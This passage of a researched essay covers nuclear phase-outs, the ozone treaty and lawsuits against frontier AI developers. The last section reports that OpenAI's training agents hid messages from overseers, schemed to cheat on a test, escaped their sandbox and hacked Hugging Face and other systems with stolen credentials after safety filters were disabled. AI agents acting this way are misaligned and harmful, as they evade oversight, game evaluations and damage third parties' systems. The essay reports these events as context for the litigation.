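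The energy companies sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could end nuclear power without paying for the reactors as if it had seized them. Parliament also owed the companies nothing for the extra years granted in 2010, which they had not earned. But it owed them compensation for production allowances from 2002 that they could no longer use, and for money spent in reliance on the extension during the few months it lasted. The court found parliament's first attempt at a compensation law inadequate. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, more than half of it to the state-owned Swedish company Vattenfall. Vattenfall in turn dropped an international arbitration claim for a much larger sum.

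The ruling shows that a legislature can close a whole industry fairly cheaply if it gives the owners enough notice. Most of the cost arose because parliament had changed its mind and because the 2002 law had promised allowances to the owners.

Three reactors were still running when Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them operate for a few more months, and they closed on 15 April 2023. Junge Freiheit's *Belgien stoppt Rückbau aller Atomkraftanlagen* (2026) notes that a government led by Christian Democrats decided on the phase-out in 2011 and a coalition led by Social Democrats completed it. Support from the main parties helped the policy last twelve years, although a poll in the week of the closures found that most Germans by then opposed it. The operators have since begun dismantling the plants and have shown little interest in restarting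 them.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Germany closed working reactors that their owners wanted to keep, so politics was the main cause. The American slowdown is harder to explain. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and none between 1979 and the late 2000s. They cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978, along with many ordered earlier. Most of this collapse came before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

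The research group AI Impacts blames regulation for much of it. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) summarises a case study by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger and writes that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies gained experience. On this account, new rules and public opposition raised costs from about 1970, so utilities built fewer plants and builders had less chance to learn how to make them cheaply.

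Other research suggests that regulation alone does not explain the tenfold figure. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation can also raise indirect costs by forcing engineers to redesign half-built plants when the rules change, so nobody can cleanly separate the causes.

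The AEC's 1973 list of causes of rising nuclear costs included licensing delays and new safety standards, but also late equipment, inflation and a shortage of skilled workers. Davis notes that the AEC said many of the same trends had raised the cost of other power stations. A nuclear plant took about 7.5 years to build, against six for one that burned coal or oil, so inflation and interest added more to its cost. American manufacturers also kept changing their designs to compete with one another. In France, where a single state utility ordered dozens of similar reactors, costs rose much more slowly.

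Growth in electricity demand slowed at the same time. Americans had been using about 7 percent more electricity each year, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth dropped to between 2 and 3 percent. The AEC had meanwhile cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Orders still did not recover, and utilities were cancelling plants they no longer needed, which suggests that slow licensing was not the main obstacle.

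Weak demand later hurt existing reactors too. Electricity use barely grew from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s and fracking made gas cheap, so about a dozen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. New reactors remained very expensive. Two that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 together cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, even though the government supported the project and had simplified licensing.

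The American case is only moderate evidence that a society can refuse a profitable technology. Public opposition and regulation raised costs, perhaps by a lot, but the market was shrinking at the same time. Korzekwa adds that it is unclear how strongly anyone was tempted to build more, because much of nuclear power's benefit is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for.

### Belgium and Italy change course

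Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors and ban new ones. Later governments postponed some of the closures, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 they negotiated ten more years of operation for the two newest reactors. In May 2025 parliament repealed the law by a large majority.

Closures continued after the repeal. Dates in World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) show that two more reactors shut permanently later that year. That left only two of the seven running. Their French owner, Engie, wanted to leave the nuclear business. In April 2026 the government stopped all dismantling and began talks to buy the whole fleet. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*, workers had been due to remove key control equipment within weeks from Tihange 1, which officials considered one of the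 best candidates for a restart.

Belgium and Engie still disagree about the price of Engie's nuclear plants and have given themselves until 12 December 2026 to settle the main terms. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a sale if the talks fail (The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026)). *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) cites a Le Monde estimate that restarting the closed reactors could cost €3 billion to €4 billion. A parliament can repeal a phase-out quickly, but reversing its effects becomes more expensive as the plants age and workers dismantle them.

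Italy has further to go because a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, effectively ended its four-reactor nuclear programme. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected it again in 2011, three months after Fukushima. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a new nuclear law by 81 votes to 51. The law does not authorise any reactors. It gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026).

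The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a survey in which about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant. Support was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste, and the small reactors the government prefers are largely unproven. The country's ban on nuclear power has lasted nearly forty years and will in practice last several more. Italy has bought a good deal of nuclear electricity from its neighbours during the ban.

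Both governments argue that they need secure energy supplies and lower carbon emissions. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake" (Mediafax's *Europa se grăbește să treacă pe energie atomică*). Data centres are a secondary reason in Europe. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, named them and AI among the causes of growing demand for electricity (RMF24's *Włochy wracają do atomu. Parlament przyjął ustawę*).

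### American restarts and data centres

Data centres matter more in the United States, where technology companies have signed contracts that make it worthwhile to reopen closed reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The owner, Constellation, plans to restart it in 2027. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is relying on government loans and grants and has contracts with rural electricity cooperatives.

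These three plants shut because gas and wind were cheaper or because repairs cost too much, not because of a ban. The restarts therefore show that demand can undo a halt caused by weak demand, but they provide less evidence about whether it can undo a political one.

States have nevertheless been removing their restrictions. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs completely between 2016 and 2022, according to the Department of Energy. New Jersey lifted its restrictions in April 2026, but the company that runs the state's reactors warned that this would not be enough to get a new one built (Nuclear News' *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026)). Eight states, including California, still have moratoria, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*.

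### Deaths and emissions from replacement fuels

When a reactor closes, other power stations have to replace its electricity, and some of them burn coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from German power plants to estimate how they would have run if the reactors that Germany closed after the Fukushima accident had stayed open. They concluded that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out's total cost was $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the annual cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Early deaths accounted for most of the cost in both versions.

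These deaths are statistical estimates. No doctor can identify a person whom the phase-out killed, and the total depends on how much harm a small increase in soot does to a large population. There is a similar dispute about Chernobyl's death toll. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that radiation from the accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, while other estimates that include the rest of Europe run to tens of thousands. At 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's phase-out would cause more than 4,000 deaths in under four years.

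As defenders of the German exit point out, renewable sources had more than made up for the lost nuclear power by 2023, and coal-fired output had fallen by about half since 2010. But with the reactors still running, the same wind and solar power could have replaced more coal. A better defence is that Germany might have built fewer renewables without the promise to leave nuclear power, which helped to build political support for them, though nobody can measure that effect. Europe's cap on carbon emissions also means that extra emissions in Germany should, in principle, force cuts elsewhere, but the cap does not protect people from the soot that coal plants emit.

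Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and replaced them mainly with imported gas, oil and coal. Electricity prices rose, and Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in a 2019 working paper that at least 1,280 people in Japan's largest cities died between 2011 and 2014 because they used less heating in cold weather. They thought this exceeded the deaths from the accident itself, almost all of which were caused by the evacuation, not radiation. Fukushima prefecture has since raised its official count of evacuation deaths to more than 2,300, so the comparison is now less clear.

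Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 early deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power. Their estimate assumes both countries could have kept their reactors running safely, which was doubtful in Japan until engineers had checked whether the reactors could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis.

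The case against closing a safe, working reactor early is strong, because its construction costs are already spent and fossil fuels often replace it. The case against refusing to build a new reactor is weaker, because a government that turns down a $15 billion reactor can spend the money on wind farms or insulation. Whether more people die as a result depends on what the government does instead.

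## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Nuclear phase-outs were national decisions, and a country that closed its reactors could keep buying nuclear electricity from its neighbours. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by contrast, are the usual example of a technology that the whole world gave up. These cheap, stable chemicals cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, filled the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. But they destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts CFCs, and legal production has almost ended. Some factories in China broke the rules during the 2010s, but scientists on other continents detected the violations.

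### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in *Nature* what happens to CFCs after people release them. The gases react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so they drift upwards until they reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

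Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is not used up, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had a mechanism and a calculation, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and they were easy to give up because deodorant, for example, works just as well from a stick. Many shoppers stopped buying them, and in 1975 the household products company S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. American sales of CFC sprays had fallen by more than half by the time the government banned nearly all of them in 1978. The EPA relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which it later used in a failed attempt to ban asbestos. In the CFC case, most manufacturers had a cheaper propellant and little reason to fight the ban.

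Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe kept them. World production dipped for a few years, but consumers and national bans had ended only one use of CFCs in a few countries. Demand for refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and electronics pushed production back up, and by the mid-1980s it was close to its 1974 level.

### The ozone hole and the agreement in Montreal

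In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provides for joint research on the ozone layer but requires no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a loss, which newspapers soon called the ozone hole.

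A lawsuit added to the pressure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and the agency settled by agreeing to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate them. American manufacturers now faced limits at home that their foreign competitors might escape, whereas a treaty would bind those competitors too.

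Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing over what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and their strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible came out two weeks after the signing. The negotiators had relied on the older theory of a slow, worldwide loss of ozone. They acted before they had proof, but they agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Governments did not commit to a complete phase-out until 1990, when the evidence was much stronger.

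### How the treaty works

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot comply by closing its factories and importing the same amount. Each member's limits are percentages of what it made and used in a baseline year. Members revised the treaty at later meetings to require rich countries to cut the main CFCs to 25 percent of their 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. Developing countries could increase their use at first and had until 2010 to reach zero.

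The treaty also made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Members later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and stopped buying refrigerators and air conditioners from them that contained the chemicals. Each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. The threat of trade restrictions probably helped persuade South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, to join in 1992.

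China and India could supply themselves, so they had less to fear from trade limits, and they held out for money. In 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027–2029 they agreed on only $695 million (VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026)), although the treaty's technical panel had estimated that at least $1.28 billion was needed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the United States and Australia had complained that the previous sum was far more than developing countries needed.

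Most treaties change slowly because each government has to ratify each new version. Members of the Montreal Protocol can instead "adjust" the schedule for any chemical already on the list, and the new limits normally bind all of them six months after formal notice. A government that objects must comply or leave the treaty. If the members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, though as of July 2026 they had never voted on anything. Under the 1987 rule, published on the website of the treaty's secretariat, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave the biggest users much power. Today it must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

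In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol first used their power to adjust limits on chemicals it already covered, and the tighter limits took effect the following March, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The treaty allowed some uses to continue. Members could approve production for purposes they agreed were essential, and for years they approved it for asthma inhalers. Recycling chemicals does not count as producing them, so airlines can still refill fire extinguishers with old stocks of halon, a related substance. The treaty also excludes ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for making other products.

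A country that breaks the rules usually gets help before punishment. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, other governments paid to close its CFC plants. The treaty's members suspended a country's trade rights for the first time in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in HCFCs. These CFC substitutes damage ozone less than CFCs do, but the treaty is now phasing them out too.

### DuPont and the dispute over substitutes

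The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by depleting ozone. It spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was inadequate, and around 1980 it dropped most of its research on substitutes. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group supported international limits on growth. But as late as 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

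Sceptics doubt that the science alone changed DuPont's mind. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that the company saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity that many companies could make. On this view, the world gave up CFCs because DuPont, their largest producer, expected a ban to create a market for more expensive replacements, which it would lead.

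Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) argues that the treaty came before the substitutes for CFCs. Chemists had known of possible substitutes for decades, but in 1987 nobody was making the most important ones on a commercial scale, and companies had not finished testing them for toxicity. The substitutes would also cost several times as much as CFCs, so no company had reason to build a plant unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. After the signing, rival manufacturers shared the cost of toxicity tests, and the first large plants for a new refrigerant opened around the end of 1990.

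Many of the solutions came from outside the companies that made CFCs. The telecommunications company Nortel had used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards. It changed the way it soldered the boards so that they no longer needed cleaning, which saved money. Few engineers had looked for such methods while the solvent was cheap and legal.

The order of events favours Parson, since the treaty led companies to develop known molecules into products. But Maxwell and Briscoe are right that DuPont gave up little. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales, and it had good reason to think replacements were possible. Governments did not face a hard choice either. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, noted in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the EPA had valued the benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at more than a hundred times the cost. By the EPA's figures, acting would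 have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. Consumers kept their refrigerators and air conditioners throughout. The case is therefore strong evidence that the world can give up a profitable substance, but much weaker evidence that it would give up the benefits that such a substance provides.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut HFC use by 80 percent by 2047, according to KT Press. By July 2026, 173 parties had ratified the amendment.

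### What the treaty achieved

The world made more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances banned by the Montreal Protocol, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2022). In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and other institutions estimated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

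Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades, some for about a century. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A November 2026 report on new findings from NASA and the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, put Antarctic recovery in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of 2026.

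The size of the ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold. Newman said it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level.

The exemption for feedstock has let factories legally emit more ozone-depleting chemicals than the negotiators expected. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that more leaks than the 0.5 percent the negotiators assumed, and that production has not fallen as they predicted. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, ozone between the tropics and the poles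 would recover about seven years late.

### The secret production of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for making insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the air should have been falling at a steady, predictable rate. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent.

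Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but Montzka's team found that demolition could explain the rise in emissions only if leaks had increased implausibly suddenly. Changes in the winds could explain only part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. The northern hemisphere had gained CFC-11 relative to the southern, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. The most likely explanation was that someone in eastern Asia was making CFC-11 again.

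In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, whose supply the government was restricting.

In 2019, a second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University, narrowed down the location using stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The instruments there recorded a spike when the wind brought polluted air. The team used weather models to trace that air back over the previous days, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce years of such spikes. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

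That explained roughly 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from another country. Measurements at Gosan reveal little about western China, as *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes for a related chemical, and much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

China inspected foam companies, demolished illegal plants and tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. A court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of one company that had used CFC-11. Officials maintained that the illegal production they found was far too small to account for the scientists' figures. But global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Enforcement is the most plausible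 reason, since the fall began soon after the illegal production was exposed. Some of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the walls of buildings and will leak for decades.

### Why scientists could catch the cheating

CFC-11 has no natural source, stays in the atmosphere for about fifty years and spreads around the planet, so an instrument in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong (AI training releases no such tracer). Legal production was also close to zero. If countries had still been allowed to make large amounts, a few thousand extra tonnes could have been mistaken for an accounting error.

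The scientists also had data that did not come from the countries they suspected. Countries report their own production under the treaty, and China's reports showed nothing wrong. But NOAA and a separate international network had both been measuring CFCs since the 1970s, long before the cheating began, and could check each other's results.

Detection still took more than five years from the first rise in emissions, and it works best for gases that escape quickly. Measurements now also indicate that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and industrial by-product, are larger than countries report. In November 2025 the treaty's members asked for further analysis of the gap, but the stations whose data might explain it are disappearing. WMO warned in September 2026 that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery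 advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

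## Lawsuits to stop frontier AI development

No treaty limits frontier AI and Congress has passed no law against developing it, so some opponents have gone to court. Since 2025, a Hawaii lawyer, nine states and five nonprofits have sued OpenAI or its rivals for court orders that would restrict their AI. As of early December 2026, no judge is known to have granted one.

### The first private suits

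Lawyers had tried to halt AI development through the courts before 2025. Courthouse News describes a class action that asked a court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products, and commercial access to them, until the company set up an independent council to approve their uses. The plaintiffs also sought cybersecurity safeguards and a compensation fund, but they dropped the suit in 2023. The next year Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a similar complaint, partly because he thought a court could not resolve its many policy grievances.

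Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he argues that OpenAI sold a defective product after removing safety measures it had once considered essential, failed to warn of known risks such as deceptive behaviour, designed its systems negligently and created a public nuisance. Hunt turned to the courts because he did not trust Congress or the president to act.

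Hunt's claims about future danger are subject to the standing rule that defeated the doctors in the mifepristone case. A federal plaintiff needs an injury of his own, but Hunt shares the risk from advanced AI with everyone else. His suit has not stopped any development. Later plaintiffs have mostly sued in state courts, where standing rules can be looser.

### Florida's case

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Florida was the first state to sue the company over design and safety, according to ABC Color's *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan shootings and make children dependent on it. The main claims are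 deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. The suspect in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had allegedly used ChatGPT, but OpenAI denies responsibility for the attack. The company calls the chatbot a general-purpose tool and says OpenAI works continuously to strengthen safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that it was a federal matter because one of the ten counts refers to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The federal judge agreed with Florida in September, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

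Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists what he wants OpenAI to do while the case continues:

- develop no new AI models without independent safeguards and a third party's approval;
- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collect no data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent;
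- stop calling ChatGPT safe or reliable, and warn users of its risks at every login;
- stop ChatGPT from claiming feelings or consciousness, or even using the first person;
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Plaintiffs in Florida normally have to show irreparable harm to get an injunction. Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, because the consumer protection law expressly allows injunctions. If the judge agrees, Florida will not have to prove that a future model is likely to hurt anyone.

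OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry rather than one company, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

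The request to stop new models is the boldest of the six and the hardest to connect to the lawsuit. Uthmeier's suit alleges that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT and that ChatGPT harmed them. If he proves his case, a judge could order OpenAI to advertise honestly, as Judge Kessler did with the cigarette makers, and could probably require age checks too. But the alleged deception doesn't extend to models OpenAI has yet to build, so Uthmeier relies on a series of hacking incidents that came to light after he sued to justify the wider order.

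### The Hugging Face intrusion

In one of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman has called it the most severe incident that OpenAI has discovered.

WPTV summarises Florida's account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was training agents to keep trying even when a task had no legitimate solution. From May, groups of agents exploited an internal program called Artifactory to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet. OpenAI did not notice for weeks. Then the messages became so frequent that the system crashed, and the company patched the flaw. It launched a new group of agents on 8 July, and they soon found the messaging method again. Part of the agents' evaluation ran on Hugging Face's servers, and more than 500 agents broke into them using stolen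 credentials from the web. Hugging Face's staff watched the attack and destroyed some of their own server clusters, but could not stop it. The attack ended on 12 July for unknown reasons.

An independent review found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test, according to California Political Review. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. In an August letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general complained that it had done so without confirming that its test environment was actually isolated.

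Other incidents followed or came to light later. OpenAI's agents had disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, and one had entered an Australian government website that held private healthcare information. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach in August and told the government on 10 September through a routine disclosure inbox.

### LASST's suit and the rule on autonomous AI

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. So on 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that somebody had to sue.

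California's anti-hacking statute forbids knowingly accessing computers without permission, but only a computer's owner or lessee can bring a civil suit under it. LASST does not claim to have been hacked, so it sued under the unfair competition law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit".

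LASST asks for much less than Florida does. OpenAI could build any model it liked as long as its agents stayed out of other people's systems. That remedy fits the violation well, but American judges dislike injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, because the defendant already has to. The word "knowingly" also leaves a gap, because OpenAI did not realise for weeks what its agents were doing with Artifactory and could say the same about the next intrusion. LASST alleges that the company either knew or was wilfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided finding out. An order requiring particular precautions, such as an outside check of every test environment, would be easier to enforce.

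A new California law, AB 316, helps LASST with part of this. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't use that defence for what its agents did. A company may still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and a plaintiff must still prove whatever state of mind the anti-hacking statute requires.

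AB 316 will probably matter most in cases about damage an AI system has already done. It does not help anyone prove that a future system will do damage. It is also a California rule, so it does not apply to claims under Florida law.

### The eight states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot, and some want OpenAI to delete data it took from minors. OpenAI said it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports.

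One of the states' demands would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no accepted test for such alignment, so a strict judge could turn the condition into a ban, much as Judge Patel's insistence on zero infringement closed Napster. A lenient judge might accept the company's own assurances.

Filing separately gives the states eight chances to win and requires OpenAI to defend itself eight times. The judges may also issue conflicting orders, and a company that trains one model for the whole country would in practice have to follow the strictest one.

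### The suit against five companies

In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November, four nonprofits asked San Francisco Superior Court to freeze the development of increasingly advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

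They too rely on the unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices as unlawful:

1. letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most mental work;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
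4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the firmest basis, since a statute already forbids the conduct and several incidents have occurred. For catastrophic risk and loss of control, the plaintiffs rely more on public nuisance, which California courts have interpreted very broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing that it poisoned children. But the companies had to pay to deal with paint already on the walls, and nobody asked the court to stop them from developing new paint. Oklahoma's highest court, by contrast, refused in 2021 to treat the sale of opioid painkillers as a public nuisance.

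No statute forbids the first two practices. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. A company that ignored its own framework would break that law, but only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The companies can also cite SB 53 in their defense. A judge who followed the Supreme Court's reasoning about tobacco laws in *Brown & Williamson* could conclude that legislators who wrote reporting rules for frontier AI expected companies to keep building it.

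The plaintiffs have another route, because the unfair competition law also covers unfair practices that break no other law. Judges have more discretion under that part of the statute, which may make them hesitant to apply it to a whole industry.

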